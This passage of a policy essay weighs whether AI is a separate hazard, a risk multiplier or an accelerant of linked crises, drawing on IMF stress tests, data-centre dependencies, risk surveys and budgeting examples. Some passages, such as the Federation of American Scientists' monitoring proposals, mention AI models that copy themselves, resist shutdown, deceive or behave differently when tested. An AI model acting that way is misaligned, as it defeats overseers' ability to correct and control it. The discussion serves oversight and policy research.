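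The IMF's stress test simulated a severe downturn that began with an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets. Most banks kept enough capital, but banks with 22 per cent of the world's banking assets came out weak, up from 18 per cent in the 2025 test. The Fund says, as quoted by MyJoyOnline, that an AI sell-off, a jump in bond yields or a major cyberattack would not necessarily threaten stability alone, but could if existing vulnerabilities amplified it.

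The official warnings overlap more than you would expect from the number of institutions issuing them. The Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) presents a letter raising concerns about borrowing, high valuations and optimism about AI. Andrew Bailey, who wrote the letter as the board's chair, is also governor of the Bank of England.

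AI spending has also weakened at least one link, the one between energy prices and economic growth. War raised energy prices, which would normally slow the world economy, but investment in AI added demand and offset part of the damage. The IMF expects growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026, the same as it forecast in April. However, the Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) reports that an energy shortage could impair the AI boom itself, in which case the energy shock would also reduce the investment that has been offsetting its effects.

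### What data centres tie together

A data centre needs electricity, water, chips, borrowed money and the consent of its neighbours. Collins, who wrote his assessment for Canadian financial firms while at the Cascade Institute, argues that problems with any one of these can now spread to the others. His figures come from other organisations' studies, and most of his energy figures are forecasts.

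Global power demand from data centres may rise from 82 gigawatts in 2025 to 219 in 2030. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double the recent level. Demand of 219 gigawatts sustained all year would amount to about 1,900 terawatt-hours, so the two forecasts agree only if the average data centre runs at about half its capacity. In Canada, data centres could take 14 per cent of the country's electricity by 2030 if companies build everything they have planned. In the United States, the figure could reach 12 per cent by 2028.

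Investment has exceeded the estimates. Collins reported in June 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure that year. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), published after first-quarter results, reported that their total capital spending would reach $725 billion, 77 per cent more than in 2025.

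Extra electricity demand from data centres can make bad weather more likely to cause a power failure. Suppose a region can generate 100 gigawatts and normally needs 90 at its summer peak. If a heatwave adds 8 gigawatts of air conditioning, the region can still meet demand. If new data centres have already added 5 gigawatts, the same heatwave takes demand to 103 and some customers lose power. Data centre operators could prevent this by agreeing to cut back or switch to their own generators for the few hours of peak demand, but the generators would not last through a failure of several days.

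The link between data centres and local politics is already visible. Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, and some authorities have stopped approving new sites. One American study that Collins cites found $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years, while another found $156 billion blocked or stalled in 2025 alone. The totals depend heavily on which projects and what kinds of delay each study counts, but both show local opposition interrupting enough investment that bondholders would notice. The Bank of England finds that uncertainty about the pace of data-centre construction has contributed to swings in asset prices.

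War could also disrupt the same investments through the supply of chips. Qatar supplies over a third of the helium that chip factories need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the production of advanced AI chips. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore both delay data centres and bring down technology shares. Estimates of the cost to the world economy range from $2 trillion to $10 trillion. Much of that would be lost even without AI, because cars, phones and factories need chips too, so these estimates are a poor guide to how much AI has strengthened the link.

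The clearest case of trouble spreading from one system to another came in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and disrupted banking, payments and business software in the region. The episode can't show that AI created or tightened the link between the military attack and the financial trouble, since the banks might have kept the same payment systems in the same buildings without AI. The AI boom may have contributed by drawing more investment in data centres to the region.

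Collins also describes a longer chain as a scenario. A drought deprives data centres of cooling water while air conditioning strains the grid. Operators cut back, and banks' AI services deteriorate. The public turns against the industry, and governments restrict water use and new building. Investors then lower their expectations, share prices fall, and the decline spreads through the indices. Public opposition and falling AI shares have both happened, but for other reasons, and nobody has yet seen a drought set off the whole sequence. The scenario is a reasonable basis for a bank's stress test, but it isn't evidence that the links between crises have tightened.

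### What the World Economic Forum's map records

The best-known picture of linked risks is the map in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, where circles represent risks and lines connect them. The Forum builds it from a survey in which experts and leaders choose the risks that a given risk would likely trigger. The more people choose a connection, the stronger it appears on the map.

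The map therefore records how many respondents believe in a link. If 600 people in 1,000 think that inequality slightly worsens polarisation, and 100 think that a cyberattack could stop every bank in a country, the first link gets a thicker line, although the second might matter far more. The respondents also read much the same news, so a year of headlines about AI could thicken the lines around it without any change in how crises spread.

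The map is also hard to use as a test of whether AI is an accelerant. It shows AI as one of the circles, and the lines from that circle represent trouble that AI might start. An accelerant would instead strengthen the lines between other circles, such as food shortages and unrest, and the survey has no question about how strong those lines would be without AI. The Forum has made this kind of claim about disinformation, calling it "a catalyst or accelerant for other climate, health, economic and geopolitical risks" in a passage that Collins quotes. The map can show that many people find that claim plausible, but finding out whether it is true takes another kind of evidence.

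### The sceptics' case

Critics of the polycrisis idea think analysts are too ready to connect events that have little to do with one another. Part of the problem is the number of possible connections. Nine global systems, the number that Lawrence and colleagues consider, make 36 pairs. If each pair had a 5 per cent chance of looking connected by accident, an analyst would have an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one false link:

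1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84

AI makes this easier, because it now has some part in almost every system and an analyst can usually find a way to include it.

Critics also argue that crises lead people to cooperate and build buffers, so a response to one crisis can ease another. Some speak of "polysolutions". The world economy in the first half of 2026 is a good example. According to the IMF, companies rerouted ships and drew on their stocks while governments supported incomes, which helped contain the damage from the war. Economies also needed less energy per unit of output than in earlier decades.

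These objections are strong against a general claim that everything is becoming entangled, but weaker against a link that somebody has traced step by step, such as the one from the drone strikes to the banks. Cooperation in one crisis also does not guarantee cooperation in the next, especially when governments have already spent the money they would need. The Bank of England says that rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to future shocks.

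A related argument is that AI may speed up warning and response. The Financial Stability Board points to better fraud detection and stronger cyber defences. Whether this helps depends on a race:

time to act = time for trouble to spread − time to detect it

Suppose trouble takes ten hours to spread from one bank to others, and staff need eight hours to detect it, which leaves them two hours to act. If AI cuts the spread to two hours and detection to one, the warning comes much earlier, but staff have only one hour to act. If AI cuts the spread to five hours instead, with detection still at one, they have four.

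Cybersecurity is currently a discouraging example. The IMF found that in over 70 per cent of cases in 2026, software companies had almost no time to repair a flaw before attackers used it, up 20 percentage points from a year earlier. It attributes more sophisticated attacks to AI but does not say how much of the increase is due to AI. It also expects AI to help defenders.

### A measurement that would settle the matter

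Researchers could compare what happened after similar shocks before and after firms adopted AI. They would first need a measure of spillover. One possibility is how far borrowing costs rise for companies outside the technology sector in the week after technology shares fall by 10 per cent. Call this s. A rise in s over time would not be enough, because higher interest rates and heavier debts could also make markets more fragile. The researchers would need a second group of markets where firms use little AI but face the same conditions:

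AI's effect = (change in s where AI use is high) − (change in s where AI use is low)

Suppose s rises from 0.20 to 0.35 percentage points in the first group and from 0.20 to 0.30 in the second. AI's effect would be 0.05 points, a third of the 0.15-point increase that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to it. This estimate would hold only if s had been changing at the same rate in both groups before AI arrived, which researchers can check.

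Cloud outages would make a cleaner test, since a technical fault usually has nothing to do with the state of the economy. Researchers could compare banks that run AI models on the affected provider with banks that use it only for storage and ordinary payments. If the first group's failures lasted longer, or interrupted more of their customers' and trading partners' business, AI would be the likely reason. For the physical channel, researchers could compare the effects of equally severe heatwaves on grids with many data centres and grids with few. They would have to account for developers choosing places with cheap and plentiful power.

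The accelerant position would gain support if shocks of the same size repeatedly caused larger spillovers where AI use was high. If a dozen such comparisons showed no difference, its supporters should give up the claim for ordinary financial shocks. Supervisors can't run this test yet because they don't know, before a shock hits, which firms rely on which models for which decisions.

Even a good result from ordinary shocks might not apply to a rare, severe one, when lenders call in their loans and everyone has to sell at once. Regulators would have to simulate that case. They could run a stress test like the IMF's twice, with and without banks' dependence on shared AI providers, and compare how many banks end up short of capital.

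## How the choice of framing changes priorities

Suppose a government asks how to spend money it has set aside to reduce risks from AI. People who see AI as a hazard would test and restrict AI systems. People who see it as a multiplier would strengthen defences against dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks and epidemics. People who see it as an accelerant would pay for spare capacity and looser connections between systems, so that a crisis in one is less likely to start a crisis in another.

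For the budget, the cost of each measure and its chance of working can matter more than which framing is right, and some measures would help regardless.

### Measures, responsible bodies and indicators

| If AI is mainly | Measures | Responsible bodies | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard | Tests before release, limits on access and autonomy, protection of models against theft | AI developers and the government institutes that test models | Attempts to evade oversight; how much AI research AI does itself |
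| A multiplier | Stronger defences in each threatened field | Health, defence and cybersecurity agencies | How far AI eases the hardest step of an attack; how fast defenders respond |
| An accelerant | Buffers, alternative suppliers and looser links between systems | Financial, energy and telecoms regulators, with someone to coordinate them | Dependence on shared suppliers; size of spillovers after similar shocks |

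Measures against a hazard require that someone outside the AI companies can check what their systems can do. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, to have the resources to test advanced models quickly and independently. It also proposes a reserve corps of specialists the government could call on in a crisis, because ordinary federal hiring is too slow. Developers would have to guard their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, since anyone who stole them could remove the safety filters.

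The federation wants governments to watch for models that try to copy themselves, resist shutdown or behave differently when tested. It warns that such monitoring can become "dashboard theater" if the results don't lead to action. A government could guard against this by agreeing on the response in advance. For example, if a model tried to copy itself to an outside computer during a test, its developer might have to keep it offline until independent testers had confirmed a fix.

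If AI is mainly a multiplier, most of the responsible bodies already exist. The federation would test defensive AI tools in public competitions and on practice networks, including tools that help organisations decide which software flaws to repair first. Military commanders would need enough time, information and authority to overrule an AI system, because a person who formally approves each decision may still do so without real scrutiny. Much of this work would need only simple indicators, such as the number of days a typical hospital takes to install an urgent patch, or the share of synthetic DNA orders that suppliers screen for dangerous sequences.

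If the work is divided by field and one model helps people with both hacking and pathogens, the cybersecurity agency and the health agency each see half the problem, and neither may have the power to restrict the model. Someone still has to deal with its developer. The federation cites Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which helped the company build safeguards against nuclear misuse, as a good example of how a specialist agency can do this.

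If AI is framed as an accelerant, the federation's most relevant advice comes from normal accident theory, which holds that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where a fault spreads before anyone understands it. The federation therefore advises against building AI into such systems without a strong reason. Where there is no alternative, it wants more testing, more backup systems and more opportunities for people to intervene. A bank might keep a second AI supplier ready, and a hospital might store a week's fuel and practise working without its AI triage service.

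Buffers like these cost money every year and look wasteful until something goes wrong. Often, nobody is responsible for them either. An energy regulator has no duty to keep card payments working, and a banking supervisor can't order a power company to build another substation. Where a government classes AI as a chronic risk, as Britain has done, someone still has to be in charge of the links between sectors.

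Some measures fit more than one row of the table. A test before release can reveal both a model's tendency to evade control and its ability to design pathogens. A week's fuel helps a hospital through a blackout whether the cause was a storm, a hostile army or an AI system out of control. The federation similarly says it would keep many of its proposals under different views of where AI is going. Tracking how much AI research is automated is a way to follow AI's spread if it is a normal technology, and serves as an early warning if it may become autonomous.

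### An invented budget

The formula R = h + m·P + c·J can show how much the choice of framing matters. The numbers below are invented, because nobody has measured m or c.

R is the expected loss of healthy life over the next ten years, as a percentage of what people would otherwise have. Without AI, existing crises acting alone contribute 7 percentage points (P) and crises setting one another off contribute another 2 (J), so R is 9 per cent. In each of three hypothetical worlds, AI raises R to 12 per cent in a different way.

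| World | AI's effect | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | h = 3% | 3% + 7% + 2% = 12% |
| Multiplier | m = 10/7 | (10/7 × 7%) + 2% = 12% |
| Accelerant | c = 2.5 | 7% + (2.5 × 2%) = 12% |

AI adds 3 percentage points in every world. A government could halve that contribution, halve P by making existing dangers less severe, or halve J by loosening the links between crises.

| Measure | Points saved in the hazard world | Points saved in the multiplier world | Points saved in the accelerant world |
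|---|---|---|---|
| Halve AI's contribution | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Halve P | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Halve J | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Halving P saves more in the multiplier world because AI would have turned the 3.5 points that the government removes into 5. Halving J works the same way in the accelerant world, where each point removed would have become 2.5.

If every measure cost the same, the government should halve P in all three worlds, even where AI is a separate hazard. This result comes from the invented numbers, in which existing crises make up most of the risk. But it shows that someone can believe AI is a separate hazard and still have good reason to spend the next pound on something else.

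The costs are unlikely to be equal. Halving P means halving the danger from war, epidemics and everything else at once, which governments have been attempting for a long time. If halving AI's contribution and halving J each cost £10 billion, and the benefit is always proportional to the spending, then which option is the best value for money depends on the price of halving P.

| Cost of halving P | Best value in the hazard world | Best value in the multiplier world | Best value in the accelerant world |
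|---|---|---|---|
| £10 billion | Reduce P | Reduce P | Reduce P |
| £30 billion | Reduce AI's contribution | Reduce P | Reduce J |
| £50 billion | Reduce AI's contribution | Reduce AI's contribution | Reduce J |

If halving P costs £30 billion, the best choice is different in each of the three worlds. This is true only when the cost is between about £23 billion and £33 billion. On either side of that range, the hazard and multiplier worlds share a best choice, and below £14 billion the best choice is the same in all three. An error in the cost estimate could therefore misdirect the budget as much as a mistake about what kind of risk AI is.

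Feasibility has a similar effect. In the multiplier world, spending £30 billion to halve P saves 5 points, or about 1.7 for every £10 billion. If the programme has only a 60 per cent chance of working, the expected saving falls to 3 points, or 1 for every £10 billion. Measures that reduce AI's contribution, which save 1.5 points for every £10 billion, would then be better value if they were more reliable.

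The identical savings from halving AI's contribution are slightly misleading, because the government would have to do something different in each world. Tests that prevent loss of control would lower h but leave c at 2.5. A government that bought them in the accelerant world would save nothing. If it thought the three worlds equally likely and paid for a measure that worked in only one of them, its expected saving would be 0.5 points:

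(1.5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.5

Halving P would save an average of 4 points and halving J an average of 1.5, because both do some good in every world. This supports broad defences when nobody knows which world is real. It also supports research to find out, since a government that knew could choose the right AI measure and save 1.5 points instead of 0.5.

When a government adopts several measures, the total reduction in harm isn't always the sum of the separate reductions. In the hazard world it is, and halving both AI's contribution and P reduces harm by 5 points. In the multiplier world, halving AI's contribution alone reduces harm by 1.5 points and halving P alone reduces it by 5. Doing both reduces it by only 5.75 points instead of 6.5, because halving P already removes part of the harm that AI would have added.

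The example leaves out at least one benefit of halving P. J would probably fall too, because trouble could start in fewer places if crises were fewer or milder. Half the money also rarely brings exactly half the benefit, since governments usually do the cheapest and easiest work first.

### Dividing up a shared risk

When two causes make each other worse, analysts can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much of the risk comes from AI. Suppose the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic depends on whether AI helps attackers and on whether biosecurity (the precautions that stop people from making or releasing dangerous pathogens) is weak. These numbers are also invented.

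| | Strong biosecurity | Weak biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| AI help | 0.3% | 1.2% |

AI triples the risk in both columns, so everyone can agree that m is 3. But it adds only 0.2 percentage points if biosecurity is strong and 0.8 if it is weak. Someone who assumes biosecurity is weak will therefore attribute four times as much risk to AI as someone who assumes that laboratories and DNA suppliers are doing their jobs.

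One solution is to average the two figures, which gives AI a share of 0.5 points. This is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It averages what a cause adds over every order in which one could introduce the causes. Weak biosecurity adds 0.3 points if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes after AI, so its share is 0.6. The shares account for the whole increase from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent:

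0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1

The choice of method can change how risks rank. Suppose a list of risks also includes an equally harmful danger that adds 0.6 points a year. AI-assisted pandemics would rank above it if counted at 0.8 points, but below it if counted at 0.5 or 0.2. AI could therefore move up the list only because the analysts changed their method, and a reader might think AI had become more dangerous.

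A government choosing what to fund can ask how much each measure would reduce the present risk of 1.2 per cent, without using these shares. Ending AI's help to attackers would lower the risk by 0.8 percentage points, strengthening biosecurity by 0.9, and doing both by 1.1. If the government strengthens biosecurity first, the AI measure will lower the risk by only another 0.2 points, which may no longer justify its cost. The Shapley value is better suited to splitting a bill, for instance if AI developers and laboratories had to pay into a common insurance fund.

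Double counting occurs when someone adds figures that include the same harm. An AI specialist could truthfully report 0.8 points of pandemic risk and a biosecurity specialist 0.9, but the sum of 1.7 is more than the entire risk of a pandemic because both figures include the 0.6 points that require both causes. If each specialist instead reported only what one cause would add without the other, the sum would be 0.5 points and would omit those 0.6.

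Readers can count the same harm twice when a list, such as the Lancet Commission's, has separate entries for AI and for dangers that AI worsens. The overlap matters little if readers use each entry to consider a particular measure, but it becomes a problem when someone totals the list or divides a budget in proportion to the entries. The compilers could publish the overlap as a separate figure, or count each harm under one heading and explain their rule.

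### What AI specialists put first

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to rank the risks from AI against one another, and it shows both the value and the limits of such lists. The researchers consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries. The core team worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, with funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data.

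The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. It ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. It covered 24 risks, but participants estimated the severity only of those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. Participants divided the points once assuming that organisations and governments would take no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

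The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | No new measures (95% interval) | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
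| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception, hacking or self-copying, that could let a system do mass harm. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states release unsafe systems because they are racing one another. The order of the five means little, since their average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5.

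Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, but with practical measures only five stayed above 10 per cent. These were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). Only 34 participants claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk, so the 12 per cent figure deserves more caution than most.

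The survey can't show which framing should guide a budget. Saeri and colleagues defined dangerous capabilities to include harm from misuse, from systems with the wrong goals and from accidents, which mixes AI as a separate hazard with AI as a multiplier. The category closest to loss of control, AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, fell from about 17 per cent to 9 per cent with practical measures. No category covers AI tightening the links between other crises, so this effect could be important without appearing in the results. The nearest category is "multi-agent risks", which includes failures that spread among AI systems.

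The categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

But if most participants were imagining the same few disasters under different headings, the combined probability might be little more than 21.5 per cent, the highest figure for any one risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask about the combined probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

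The 10 per cent figures cover events far less severe than extinction. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some current harms already cost more than that each year. Forecasting tournaments that defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths produced probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The survey put a permanent authoritarian regime on the same level as a million deaths, although some participants may have thought the regime far worse.

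The participants were specialists in AI risk, a group that gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Some participants volunteered, which may have attracted people who were already worried, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. They answered before the AI break-ins of 2026, so their estimates for some risks may be too low by today's standards, while others may be too high.

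The ranking of risks also changed with the question. When participants chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 per cent. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. One possible reason is that participants could choose risks outside their own fields.

For budgeting, the most serious gap is that the researchers did not ask what any measure would cost or how well it would work. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, but this does not necessarily mean that money would do the most good there. The researchers described the practical measures only briefly, so participants may have imagined quite different policies. A risk with a higher starting figure also has more room to fall. The survey therefore gives only a rough idea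 of how much the measures could reduce each risk.

Its findings on responsibility are more useful. Participants considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but gave the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This split is normal in safety regulation. Airline passengers, for example, suffer most in a crash but aren't responsible for inspecting the engines. However, mandatory standards and liability give aircraft manufacturers a reason to protect passengers, and similar rules for AI are still new or missing.

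The companies that supply computing power and data got comparatively little responsibility. Someone who sees AI as an accelerant could reasonably object, because a failure at one cloud provider can disrupt many organisations at once. They would want stricter rules on backup capacity for those companies, and would want customers to be able to switch provider.

Safeguards inside AI models can't deal with every risk on the list either. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary page, suggests competition policy and labour protections for problems caused by concentrated markets or the replacement of human work. These policies would fall to competition authorities and labour ministries, which have little to do with testing AI models.

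### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

A framing could also change priorities by changing what people worry about. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* discusses these and other critics, who felt that the possibility of extinction was getting too much attention. If they are right, presenting AI as a catastrophic hazard could weaken support for work on bias, fraud or job losses, an effect that the invented budget leaves out.

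In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, two in the United States only and one in both the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, which warned of existential risks from AI, described its immediate harms or praised its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

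Reading about existential risks made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall as a result. In the first experiment, these readers also rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher, and the third experiment gave weaker evidence of the same effect.

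One result did suggest that existential warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the warnings rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants generally thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

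The results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more fear of one risk means less fear of another. They fit Gilardi's comment in a University of Zurich statement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But the participants read a few headlines once, and years of news coverage might affect them differently.

The experiments also measured public opinion, while much of the dispute is about institutions, where ministers have limited time, foundations limited money and regulators limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in its review of the debate. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible, and it treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

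Critics who make the institutional claim still have to show cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes the argument step by step. In one version, talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid progress that followed made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, that would not prove that anyone neglected present harms as a result.

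Whether warnings of extinction draw money away from AI's present harms probably depends on whether the total budget can grow. Suppose a government spends £100 million a year on present harms. If the warnings lead it to move £30 million of that to research on loss of control, £70 million remains for present harms, and the critics are right that the warnings divert money. If the government instead raises the total to £150 million and spends £40 million of it on loss of control, £110 million remains for present harms, £10 million more than before.

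Researchers could find out which is more common by tracking grants, regulators' staff time and parliamentary hearings by topic over several years. They would have to compare places where warnings of extinction became prominent with similar places where they did not, because spending on every kind of AI risk may have risen after ChatGPT's release. A fall in the share going to present harms would not prove the critics right, because the amount could still rise, as it does in the £150 million example, where the share falls from 100 to 73 per cent.
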